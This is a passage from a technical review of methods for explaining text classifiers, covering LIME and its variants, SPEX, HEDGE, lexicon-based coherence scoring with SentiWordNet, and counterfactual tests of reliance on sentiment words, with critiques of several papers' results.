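|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.444 | 0.458 | 0.764 | 0.783 |
| Convolutional | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.719 |
| BERT | 0.134 | 0.479 | 0.060 | 0.411 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that LIME cannot fully interpret BERT. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and Shah's deletion test, in which LIME beat the other standard methods on the closely related RoBERTa, or with Leemann and colleagues' result for BERT. A difference in LIME's settings seems a more likely cause of LIME's poor result than BERT itself. Chen and colleagues' test also doesn't evaluate explanations of phrases, because it uses only HEDGE's scores for single words.

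HEDGE needs many calls to the classifier for long texts. A text of n words has n(n − 1)/2 candidate cuts over the whole procedure, or 171 for a 19-word sentence and 26,335 for a 230-word review. Each cut needs at least four calls, although a program can reuse many of the results. To limit the computation, HEDGE uses only a couple of neighbouring pieces when it measures an interaction. It can group only adjacent words, so a group that links a "not" at the start of a sentence to a "bad" at the end must include everything between them.

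In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) introduce a method of the same name that can find combinations of words anywhere in a text. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies the pair.

SPEX writes the classifier's output as a sum of terms for words and combinations of words. If each word counts as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is missing, the "not bad" classifier is

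f = 0.45 + 0.15 · not + 0.00 · bad + 0.20 · not · bad

This matches all four probabilities exactly. Each squared coefficient is the amount of variation its term explains. The pair accounts for 0.04 of the total 0.0625, or 64%, and LIME's surrogate missed this part.

The difficulty is finding the right combinations. A text of 256 words has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter, and chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique that engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Each important combination leaves its own pattern of changes across the masks, and SPEX decodes the pattern to find the words involved. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the number of calls is about

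3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂(n)

or roughly 31,000 for 256 words, six times LIME's default. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is a cheaper successor, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) puts the calls now needed for similar faithfulness at a tenth of the original number.

On long inputs, SPEX predicted a classifier's outputs for masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score single words. Kang and colleagues measured this on 10,000 random masks per text, each of which hid about half the words. A good score therefore shows that SPEX describes the classifier's behaviour on heavily damaged texts, which may not be what a user wants to know.

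A test of GPT-4o mini shows the value of SPEX more clearly. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and the model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that the combination of those two words with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model had matched the prompt to the familiar version of the puzzle. People still have to interpret such combinations one by one, which Kang and colleagues admit can be slow. SPEX can also fail when the output depends on a great many combinations at once.

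### Texts unlike anything in the training data

HEDGE and SPEX still rely on texts with missing words. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) argues that such texts lie outside the model's training data and therefore give misleading explanations. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) adds that a model may behave erratically on them. If so, a word's weight may reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar rather than to the loss of the word.

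Rychener et al. (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, trained a program to distinguish altered texts from unaltered ones. It did much better when they removed words than when they removed whole sentences, where its performance was close to chance. The result held for Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit comments and newspaper articles. This supports Rezaee and colleagues' choice to delete sentences when explaining long answers. But the experiment doesn't show how much the deletions distort word weights, because a model can still make a sensible prediction for a text that is easy to recognise as damaged.

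An example in *Double Trouble* (2021) shows how hard this is to judge. A classifier labels the review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" positive with a confidence of 1.0, and the confidence stays at 1.0 when any one word is removed, even "entertaining". "Enormously" and "of any age" may be favourable enough on their own, as "superb" was without "perfect", or the network may be overconfident about fragments, and the outputs are consistent with both explanations.

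One can reply that strange texts still show how a classifier behaves. The probability for "enormously for moviegoers" is the classifier's real output, and people do write ungrammatical reviews. Strange texts can also expose real faults. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that rated a review 0.710 positive. Changing "for the masses" to "for wonderful masses" raised this to 0.820, so the classifier gives credit for "wonderful" even in a phrase that makes little sense and doesn't praise the film.

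The reply works well if we are asking what the classifier might do, but less well if we are asking why it labelled *this* review positive. That explanation shouldn't depend on how the classifier handles fragments that nobody would send it. The distinction matters for BERT, but hardly at all for a word-counting classifier like the one in Botari and colleagues' example.

Developers can reduce the problem by training the classifier on texts with missing words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* recommends this and finds that it makes the altered texts much less out-of-distribution for the model, whatever replaces the missing words. But this training produces a new classifier, so anyone who has to explain one already in use needs to change the perturbed texts instead.

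### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Kim and colleagues solve this problem by averaging the classifier's prediction over the words that could plausibly fill the gap. A language model supplies the candidates and their probabilities. This keeps the sentences fluent, but it changes what the weight means. Suppose the language model fills the gap left by "entertaining" with another favourable word nine times out of ten, and the classifier gives 0.95 to those versions and 0.45 to the rest. The average is 0.90. If the original scored 0.95, the word appears to contribute only 0.05, even though the classifier relies heavily on having some favourable word in that place. The drop is small mostly because the word was easy to guess from its context.

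*Finding Structure in Language Models* also describes drawing the replacements independently of the remaining words. This avoids putting back what the context suggests, but it produces odd sentences again.

MeLIME makes a smaller change, replacing one randomly chosen word with a word that has a similar word vector. It then measures how the predictions vary for each position, generating new texts in batches until the results stabilize. In the review above, replacing "refreshing" with "dull" lowered the probability of positive from 0.710 to 0.470, and MeLIME correctly gave "refreshing" high importance.

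Words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors, as in the earlier example of "good" and "bad", so a word's importance depends partly on which neighbours it has. Changing one word at a time also hides overlaps like the one between "perfect" and "superb". MeLIME's only test on text used one review and one simple classifier with 75% accuracy, so there is little evidence about how well it would work with BERT.

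In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to write the neighbouring texts. They point out that LIME can only make subsets of the original words, which may all get the same label and so reveal little about where the prediction would change. LLiMe uses a wider vocabulary and steers the language model with the classifier's outputs until the new texts cover every label. It also returns the edits that would affect the prediction most. But a free rewrite can change several things at once, making it unclear which change moved the prediction.

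LIME-LLM, the variant by Mihaila and colleagues, tries to keep the fluent wording without losing track of the changes. It works as follows:

1. Choose a mask that says which words to keep.
2. Have a language model write one text for that mask, keeping those words exactly and filling the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on the new text.
4. After 20 texts, fit a linear surrogate to the masks and probabilities, as in ordinary LIME.

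In half the texts, the language model must fill the gaps in ways that preserve the predicted label. In the other half, it must try to change the label, and the prompt forbids it from replacing important words with synonyms. The closeness weight is the average of two measures of similarity to the original text, one based on shared words and the other on meaning.

One prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all 20 texts. Explaining 150 predictions took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each, compared with 11 hours for LLiMe.

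### What LIME-LLM's scores measure

Mihaila and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (sentences that break the rules of grammar). The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a word marked by annotators ranks above an unmarked one. Random rankings score 0.5 on average.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
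|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so it needs access to the network's parameters. LIME-LLM scores higher on all three datasets without that access. But the scores measure plausibility, so they don't show that LIME-LLM's explanations are more faithful.

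Mihaila and colleagues explain LIME's failure on CoLA by saying that broken sentences provide no signal when the task is to judge grammar. But no signal would give a score near 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255, which means it consistently ranked the marked words too low. Reversing its rankings would give 0.745, higher than any method's score in the table.

A mix-up of labels could cause this. By default, Ribeiro's software explains the label numbered 1, which in CoLA means "acceptable", but every CoLA sentence in the test was unacceptable. Explaining the wrong label would reverse the sign of every word's weight. On SST-2, where half the texts were positive and half negative, the errors would roughly cancel and leave a score near 0.5, which is what LIME got. This is a guess, but it fits the scores better than the broken-sentence explanation does.

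The kernel width of 0.75 is also puzzling. Mihaila and colleagues call it a default, but it is the software's default for tabular data, and the default for text is 25. If they used 0.75, a text missing one of 19 words would have a closeness weight of about 0.002, and a text missing two would have practically none. The surrogate would learn almost entirely from single deletions, and the ridge penalty would shrink its weights to nearly zero.

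LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 is also small for a test with 50 sentences, and it depends on the language model. LIME-LLM's score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 wrote the texts. Integrated gradients scored higher than LIME-LLM on SST-2, 0.483 to 0.425, on a second measure, PR-AUC, which is higher when fewer unmarked words appear near the top of a method's list.

It is unclear how independent the annotators were. The main text describes two people labelling the test sentences, but an appendix says that for SST-2 and CoLA they checked word lists that a language model had proposed. The model chosen to propose such lists was an earlier version of Claude. If the appendix is right, LIME-LLM may have gained from being compared against lists proposed by a model similar to the one it uses.

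The method's design may also favour plausible explanations. To change the label, LIME-LLM tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Suppose that "moving" is missing from most of the resulting texts, but the language model changes the label by writing "fails to" in a different gap. The surrogate may then assign the drop to "moving". It is unlikely to separate the two effects with only 20 texts, since a 19-word sentence needs 19 word weights and an intercept. Small words like "a" and "can" would rarely be targeted, so a classifier that depended on them could still get a plausible explanation.

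Planting a shortcut in the training data would be a much better test of LIME-LLM. Toxic text may be a practical obstacle, however. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters stopped its language model from writing such text.

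## Scoring explanations against a list of sentiment words

An explanation can be faithful to the model even if its words are poor reasons for the prediction. A reader can quickly judge the words for one film review, but SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences and IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so Chen and Ji automated the judgement. Their program looks up LIME's top words in SentiWordNet, a sentiment lexicon, and checks whether their sentiment matches the prediction.

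### The coherence score

For each test text, the procedure is:

1. Run LIME on the predicted label and take the words with the largest weights (three in Chen and Ji's examples).
2. Look up each word's positive, negative and neutral scores in SentiWordNet. The three scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. Add up the scores to decide whether the keywords are positive overall, negative overall, or neither.
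4. Compare the result with the classifier's prediction.

An explanation counts as coherent if its keywords have a polarity that matches the prediction, or if they have no polarity and the prediction is wrong. The coherence score is the share of test texts with coherent explanations.

| Polarity of the keywords | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the prediction | Coherent | Coherent |
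| Opposite to the prediction | Not coherent | Not coherent |
| None | Not coherent | Coherent |

Chen and Ji include the second condition because, in their view, a lack of sentiment words explains why the classifier went wrong. That may be true of some mistakes, but the condition makes the score harder to interpret. A classifier that never relied on a sentiment word would still score 0.15 at 85% accuracy and 0.30 at 70% accuracy. A less accurate classifier can therefore score higher without relying on sentiment words any more often, so the score allows a fair comparison only between classifiers that are about equally accurate.

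In the film review from the start, the keywords "a", "moving" and "can" get a positive score of 0, and "perfect", "comfort" and "truly" get 0.625. Most readers also prefer the second list, but its whole score comes from "truly", which could just as easily introduce criticism. "Perfect" and "comfort" add nothing, and "moving" scores 0 even though it is praise in this review.

### How SentiWordNet scores a word

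SentiWordNet adds sentiment scores to WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and gives each meaning a short definition. *SENTIWORDNET 3.0* (Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2010) describes how a program produced the scores. It started from seven clearly positive and seven clearly negative words and followed WordNet's links to collect related words and opposites. Eight classifiers then learned from the definitions of the collected words, and the average of their outputs gave every meaning a first score. Finally, the program raised or lowered each meaning's score according to the words in its definition, on the assumption that positive words tend to define positive words.

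SentiWordNet's scores are useful but rough. For example, "goody-goody", which is usually disparaging, is among the ten most positive meanings. Baccianella and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of about 1,000 meanings. When people rated one meaning as more positive than another, SentiWordNet's scores put them in the wrong order 28% of the time, counting a tie as half an error. The error rate for negativity was 23%. Giving every meaning the same score would produce an error rate of 50%.

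Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, call SentiWordNet "very noisy" and note that most of its meanings have no polarity at all.

Scoring keywords adds another problem, because LIME returns words and SentiWordNet scores meanings. The standard Python interface, which Potts documents in *Source code for nltk.corpus.reader.sentiwordnet*, returns eleven meanings for "slow", including "decelerate", "dense" and "boring". Somebody has to turn these into one score. Gatti and Guerini (2012), in *Assessing Sentiment Strength in Words Prior Polarities*, use the adjective "cold" as an example:

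| Meaning of "cold" | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Fifth | 0.625 | 0 |

The first meaning gives a score of −0.75, and the fifth gives +0.625. Averaging the positive and negative scores separately across all five meanings, then subtracting the negative average from the positive one, gives 0.15 − 0.375 = −0.225.

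Gatti and Guerini tested 14 such formulas, including three random baselines, against people's ratings of about 1,000 words, using an earlier version of SentiWordNet. The best formulas averaged over a word's meanings. On the simpler task of classifying words as positive or negative, the best F1 score was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Using only the first, most common meaning was no better than using a random one. Only 55% of the entries had a nonzero score for at least one meaning, though some of the rest were neutral words or unusual uses, such as "yellow" as a verb.

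Chen and Ji don't say which formula they used. The zero for "perfect" would make sense if their program took the first meaning in the list. The Python interface lists nouns first, then verbs, then adjectives, so the verb meanings of "slow" come before the adjective meanings, and the first entry for "perfect" is a noun, the grammatical tense. If the program did take the first meaning, averaging over the adjective meanings would have fixed the problem.

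Averaging would not fix every error. SentiWordNet rates "merry" as equally positive and negative, according to *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018), so the word's two scores would cancel out. *Analysis of opinionated text for opinion mining* (2016) notes that SentiWordNet may rate a criticism such as "one-dimensional" as neutral, and recommends looking up such words in a second lexicon.

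### Training on reviews without their sentiment words

Chen and Ji built the score to test a training method meant to make a classifier rely more on sentiment words without losing accuracy. They copied training reviews, removed the words that SentiWordNet lists as having sentiment, and added the copies to the training data. For example, "I like this movie" becomes "I this movie". The copies get a third label, for text that is neither positive nor negative. At test time, the program ignores this label and picks the higher-scoring of the other two.

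The stripped copies are meant to teach the classifier to rely on the words removed from them. If "like" is the only difference between a positive review and a text with the third label, then "like" must be what makes the review positive. Chen and Ji also tried adding reviews from a neutral class, but that helped very little, probably because neutral reviews still contain sentiment words.

A second version uses a search program instead of the lexicon. The program swaps words in a review for synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. Chen and Ji then delete the swapped words from the original review and give the result the third label. The classifier is sensitive to these words, whether or not they express sentiment. In one example, they include "film" and "problem". The search is slow, and Chen and Ji used it only with the convolutional network.

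| Data and classifier | Ordinary training | Sentiment words removed | Swapped words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, convolutional | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SST-2, LSTM | 0.64 | 0.66 | – |
| MR, convolutional | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| MR, LSTM | 0.64 | 0.65 | – |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.78 | 0.81 | – |

The table gives coherence scores for LIME's explanations. Accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, except on MR, where the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.80.

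All nine comparisons favour the new training, but some of the gains are small enough to be chance. On SST-2's 1,821 test sentences, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 0.016, so a gain of 0.05 is unlikely to be chance, but a gain of 0.02 could easily be. MR has only 1,066 test sentences and a standard error of about 0.021, so neither of the lexicon-based gains there is convincing. On IMDB the standard error is about 0.004, and all three gains are far larger. These standard errors treat the two scores as independent, but both classifiers explain the same reviews, so the real errors are probably somewhat smaller. They also leave out the variation between copies of the same network trained with different random seeds, which can't be estimated here because Chen and Ji give only one score for each classifier.

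### What a random list would score

Random words also get a coherence score above zero, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that the classifier has good reasons about two thirds of the time.

Suppose 20% of the words in a review have a polarity in the lexicon, 60% of those agree with the prediction, and the classifier is 85% accurate. Three words picked at random all lack a polarity 51% of the time. On balance, they agree with the prediction 29% of the time, if all scores are the same size and ties split evenly. Adding the wrong predictions that qualify under the second condition gives a coherence score of about 0.37. If 40% of the words have a polarity, the score rises to about 0.51.

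The higher figure may be closer to the truth for Chen and Ji's word list. They expect a word that matches SentiWordNet to be "very likely" a sentiment word, but in their own example the program reduces "michel piccoli's moving performance is this films reason for being" to "michel piccoli's this films reason for being". It removes "moving", which received no positive score in the other review, but also "performance" and even "is".

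So the real range of the score may be roughly 0.4 or 0.5 to 1, which would make 0.65 a fairly modest result. Chen and Ji report no random baseline, although they could easily have computed one by picking three words at random from each review and scoring them in the same way.

The baseline also depends on the length of the text, because a 268-word review has more strong sentiment words to choose from than a 19-word sentence. IMDB's scores are at least 0.10 above SST-2's for every classifier in the table, but this gap doesn't show that classifiers have better reasons for labelling long reviews.

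### Too few samples for long reviews

Chen and Ji used 600 perturbed texts per explanation. That may be enough for SST-2, but Burger and colleagues found that IMDB explanations were still changing a lot with fewer than about 4,000 perturbed texts. If a review has 150 distinct words, 600 perturbed texts give LIME four observations for each weight it estimates.

The kernel was also almost flat. Chen and Ji measured the cosine distance between the network's internal vectors for the original and perturbed texts and set σ² to 10. A perturbed text at a distance of 1, which is very far for cosine distance, gets a closeness weight of exp(−1/10), or 0.90. So LIME gave fragments of a review nearly as much influence as almost complete copies, and its word weights are averages over all of them.

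Random error in the weights can affect the two classifiers' scores differently. Most words in a review are neutral, so these errors mostly push neutral words into the top three and lower the score. The score falls less for a classifier with larger weights for its sentiment words, because neutral words are less likely to outrank them by chance. The gain on IMDB could therefore come from larger weights, without any change in which words matter most. Repeating the experiment with 5,000 samples or more would show whether the gap remains.

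### Is the gain circular?

The same lexicon is used to strip the training texts and to score the explanations. The new classifier could therefore learn to respond to SentiWordNet's entries, including mistakes such as "is", and gain coherence without having better reasons.

The classifiers trained on swapped words never used the lexicon, but their scores still rose by 0.02 to 0.03. That is between half and two thirds of the gain from the lexicon method on the same data, so the shared word list cannot explain the whole gain.

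But both versions share another feature that could raise the score: they teach the classifier about texts with missing words, and LIME's perturbed texts are texts with missing words. Take two imaginary classifiers and the review "a perfect film":

| Classifier and text | Positive | Negative | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, "a perfect film" | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| Ordinary, "a film" | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
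| Retrained, "a perfect film" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Retrained, "a film" | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Deleting "perfect" lowers the probability of positive by 0.35 for the ordinary classifier and by 0.83 for the retrained one. Yet both make the same choice between positive and negative. On "a film", both give positive one and a half times the probability of negative. The retrained classifier has only learned to recognise when words have been deleted from a text, perhaps partly from broken grammar such as "I this movie".

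Chen and Ji apply LIME to the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, which could make this effect smaller, but training on the third label also lowers the raw positive score of stripped texts. A simple remedy is to apply LIME to the difference between the raw positive and negative scores. In the example, that difference is 0.41 for "a film" with either classifier, so the third label doesn't affect it. If coherence still rose, the new training would have changed how the classifier chooses between positive and negative.

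A more basic limit of the score is that one could get a nearly perfect result without running the classifier on any perturbed texts, by listing the words in the review whose lexicon scores fit the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case, in which a separate program learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote. Its output may be convincing, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model's reasoning. Coherence measures plausibility, so it is informative about a classifier only when other tests have shown that the explanations are faithful.

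Chen and Ji's second explanation method compares the network's internal vector for each word with its vector for the whole review and lists the most similar words. For the ordinary convolutional network on IMDB, this method scores 0.23 and LIME scores 0.76. The classifier and the reviews are the same, so the gap of 0.53 comes from the choice of explanation method. By comparison, the new training changed LIME's score by 0.04.

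### What the students accepted

Because the lexicon was incomplete, Chen and Ji also asked seven graduate students to judge explanations. The students saw LIME's keywords for the ordinary and retrained convolutional networks in random order, apparently for 100 sentences from each of SST-2 and MR. They applied the same two conditions but decided for themselves whether the keywords were positive or negative.

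| Data | Training | Students | Lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment words removed | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| MR | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MR | Sentiment words removed | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Chen and Ji conclude that the two measures are positively correlated and that this justifies the automatic one. The correlation rests on four pairs of numbers, two of which differ from the other two mainly in the training method. The students' gain of 0.07 on SST-2 is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of judgements are independent, which is encouraging but far from certain. The students also chose which explanation in each pair was better, which would have been the most direct test, but the paper doesn't report their choices.

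On SST-2, the lexicon rejected 44 of the ordinary network's 100 explanations, and the students rejected 15. In this sample, the students must therefore have accepted the keywords in at least 29 of the 44 apparent failures, or at least 65%. The students may have been too generous, since they knew the prediction and could read a vague word as supporting it. Even so, the disagreement is about four times as large as the gain the score is supposed to detect.

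### Four causes of a low score

Chen and Ji's examples show that explanations can be rejected for very different reasons. One reviewer writes that a film is "sandwiched in between the most impossibly dry account of kahlo's life imaginable". The ordinary network correctly labels this negative, and LIME returns "dry", "'re" and "sandwiched". The explanation gets no polarity and therefore fails, even though "dry" is the reviewer's complaint. The cause is a gap in the lexicon, which a person can spot by reading the keyword in its sentence.

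The "'re" beside it is harder to justify. It could be an error by LIME, which should disappear from the list when the user reruns LIME with more samples. If it stays, the classifier may have learned a shortcut, which the user can check by counting how often "'re" occurs in positive and negative training reviews.

The remaining cause is that the classifier handled the sentence correctly. In "not bad", a good classifier gives "bad" a positive weight, but the lexicon scores "bad" as negative, so the explanation can appear to contradict a correct prediction. Other reviews have no sentiment words. *DuTrust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) collected many of these from users of a Chinese sentiment service, and its annotators created more by rewriting other texts. In one rewritten text, a customer will never visit a photo shop again, and in another, a store has a wide range of flies and mosquitoes.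 Any faithful explanation of a correct prediction for these texts would probably fail the coherence test.

The right response depends on the cause. A shortcut is a reason to retrain the classifier, a lexicon gap is a reason to change the lexicon, and good use of context is a reason to change neither. To see which cause is most common, a developer can draw 100 rejected explanations at random and sort them by hand. If 60 are lexicon gaps and 10 look like shortcuts, the developer can look at the lexicon first. The overall score doesn't show this breakdown.

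A few accepted explanations are worth checking in the same way, because a bad reason can also match the lexicon. A classifier that had memorised the film title *Life Is Beautiful* would get credit for "beautiful". In another of Chen and Ji's examples, a reviewer says that *Treasure Planet* "maintains a brisk pace as it races through the familiar story". The keywords for the ordinary network, "treasure", "pace" and "a", have no polarity. For the retrained network they are "brisk", "treasure" and "familiar", which count as positive. "Brisk" is a good reason, but "treasure" still comes from the title, and calling a story "familiar" isn't really praise.

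### Other word lists

A lexicon with one score per word, such as VADER, avoids some of SentiWordNet's problems, because nobody has to choose between eleven meanings. Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 candidate words, abbreviations and emoticons, and asked ten people to rate each one from −4 to 4. They kept about 7,500 whose average was not zero and on which the raters broadly agreed, so "is" would probably have been excluded. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

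Another option is Hu and Liu's list, which has 2,006 positive words and 4,783 negative ones but no ratings of how strong each word is. Khoo and JohnKhan (2018), in *Lexicon based sentiment analysis*, compared several lexicons and recommended this one for product reviews. Because the list has more than twice as many negative words as positive ones, explanations of negative predictions may score higher on coherence. Reporting the score separately for each predicted label would show whether they do.

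Every such list still scores words out of context. Hutto and Gilbert give the example of "catch", which is negative when it means a hidden problem in a contract but neutral when it means fish. It helps to choose two or three lexicons before seeing any results and report the scores from all of them. A classifier that improves under SentiWordNet, VADER and Hu and Liu's list has probably not just learned the quirks of one list. Chen and Ji could have removed most of the worry about circularity by stripping words with one lexicon and scoring explanations with another.

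### Words that people marked

Researchers can ask people to mark the words in each text that justify its label, instead of using a lexicon. Wang and colleagues did this for their Chinese texts. Each marked set of words had to be enough to determine the label, make sense by itself, and contain no unnecessary words. A text could have several sets if each was sufficient. For the sentence about the photo shop, the annotators marked "never visit again", which no lexicon of single words would pick out.

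Wang and colleagues also made their data deliberately difficult by including equal numbers of texts with one clear sentiment, texts with mixed sentiments, and texts with no obvious emotional words. None of the models they tested did well against the marked explanations.

Marked words solve the context problem, but they are slow to produce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also classifies comparing explanations with marked words as a test of plausibility, not faithfulness.

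Asking people directly may be a better way to compare two classifiers than using either kind of list. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) did this for an ordinary model and one trained on human-marked words, using 200 cases in which both models were right and reasonably confident. Crowd workers judged whether each model's highlighted words were a sensible explanation and, if both were, which was better and by how much. Using only cases that both models got right also avoids anything like Chen and Ji's second condition.

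### Training without a word list

A developer can push a classifier towards sentiment words more directly than with stripped reviews. For example, Sidarenka (2019), in *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter*, built a neural network whose attention draws on a sentiment lexicon. But any method of this kind is limited by the gaps in its lexicon. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, also warn that forcing a model to match human judgements can reduce its accuracy. Their method, VMASK, instead lets the classifier learn which words are important.

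VMASK gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of being kept. During training, it draws at random according to these probabilities and blanks out the vectors of the words that lose. Training then maximises

E[log p(y | kept words)] + β · H

The first term rewards correct labels predicted from the words that are kept. H is the entropy of the keep-or-drop choices, which is greatest when every word has a probability of 0.5, and β sets its weight. A word that doesn't help with the task stays near 0.5, and a useful word moves towards 1 because dropping it lowers accuracy. After training, the classifier multiplies each word's vector by its probability, which weakens the unhelpful words.

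On Yelp reviews, the most frequent words had values around 0.5, and the top sentiment words had values above 0.8, including rare ones such as "funnest" and "craveable" that a general lexicon could easily lack. Accuracy rose slightly, from 89.1% to 90.1% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 91.8% to 93.0% for BERT.

For this paper, Chen and Ji dropped the coherence score and used a deletion test. They removed LIME's top five words and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability, in percentage points:

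| Classifier | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, VMASK | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, VMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 16.5 | 18.9 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| LSTM | 17.0 | 22.1 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| BERT | 35.9 | 46.9 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

The figure of 35.9 for ordinary BERT is much higher than LIME's 13.4 in Chen and colleagues' HEDGE experiment, which deleted about four words from each SST-2 sentence. The difference is another sign that LIME's settings, not BERT, caused the poor result there.

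The deletion test uses no lexicon, so it avoids the circularity of the coherence score. But a larger fall can mean either that LIME describes the VMASK classifier more faithfully or that this classifier depends more heavily on a few words. Measuring the fall after random deletions would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The test also doesn't take into account which words the classifier relies on, so the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" might have scored very well.

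Chen and Ji therefore still go back to sentiment words when they discuss individual reviews. They object that LIME's lists for the ordinary classifiers include "plot", "of" and "to", while the VMASK lists contain words whose sentiment matches the prediction. The objection is fair for "of" and "to" but less clear for "plot", since reviewers may bring up the plot mainly when something is wrong with it.

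### Conclusions from a few plots

Many applied papers skip the scoring and look at one or two explanations. Das, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Education*, trained DistilBERT on course comments from 478 students and one teacher. The model reached 96% accuracy. They present LIME plots for one positive and one negative comment, and conclude that the model relies significantly on "sentiment-laden words".

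Das and colleagues list "helps", "think" and "effective" for positive comments, and "problems", "face" and "not helpful" for negative ones. "Think" and "face" express no sentiment. "Face" probably comes from students writing about the problems they face, so it may be a stand-in for complaints in this dataset. Das and colleagues mention that LIME sometimes picks out neutral words, but they treat the plots as a reason to trust the model. The dataset has fewer than 500 responses, so they could have run LIME on every test comment, counted the sentiment words among the top three, and compared that count with the count for randomly chosen words.

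LIME is unnecessary for a linear classifier. Taboada et al., in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, describe an experiment by Brooke on 2,000 film reviews. Brooke read the 100 most positive and negative words directly from a support vector machine that was 85.1% accurate. Many of the words were predictable, such as "worst" and "waste". This method covers the whole model and involves no sampling.

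People can also prefer an explanation method because the words it highlights look sensible. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) retrain a network several times and select words to which the copies respond in similar ways. In their main example, a negative IMDB review of a Steven Seagal film, this method highlights phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot", while an ordinary gradient method highlights neutral words. They count this as a success for their method. But selecting words on which several networks agree tends to hide the peculiarities of any one network. If the network being explained did react to the neutral words, the gradient method gave the more faithful explanation.

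## Changing the text to test reliance on sentiment words

If LIME's lists suggest that a classifier relies on sentiment words, a developer can test this by changing those words in many reviews and rerunning the classifier. The test doesn't require LIME's surrogate model or kernel width, but the developer has to know the right answer for each changed text.

### Removing and swapping words

The simplest test deletes every word in the reviews that a sentiment lexicon lists, then measures accuracy again. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 62%. Deleting any words damages a text, so the developer should also delete the same number of random words from each review and compare. If that lowers accuracy only to 85%, deleting the sentiment words lowers accuracy by 23 points more than deleting random ones. The classifier's 62% is still 12 points above the 50% it would get by guessing, so it must also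 be using something else, perhaps sentiment words that the lexicon lacks or a shortcut.

Counting changed predictions would be less informative than measuring accuracy, because a two-label classifier must output a label even when it has no evidence. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that hid the whole text of each review from three small language models. The label changed only about half the time. Gemma-2B labeled every hidden review negative, so none of its negative predictions could change. Only 19% of Llama 3-8B's responses noted that the review was missing.

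Swapping words avoids the gaps that deleting them leaves. Replacing "excellent" with "awful" leaves a fluent sentence and reverses the correct label, so a classifier that relies on sentiment words should reverse its prediction. Replacing "film" with "movie" should change neither the label nor the prediction. A program can make such swaps in short sentences, but it will make mistakes in a 268-word review, where the opinion may be spread over several paragraphs and "moving" may not be praise.

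### Reviews rewritten by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to revise 2,500 IMDB reviews, half of them positive. The workers changed each review so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. This took about five minutes per review. Kaushik and colleagues read the revisions, rejected about 2%, and set aside 488 pairs of original and revised reviews for testing.

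Both versions of a review have the same film, genre and plot, and differ mainly in the opinion. A classifier that relies on the opinion should reverse its prediction between the two versions, while one that relies on the genre will make the same prediction for both and get one of them wrong.

| Classifier | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Rewritten reviews, after training on both kinds |
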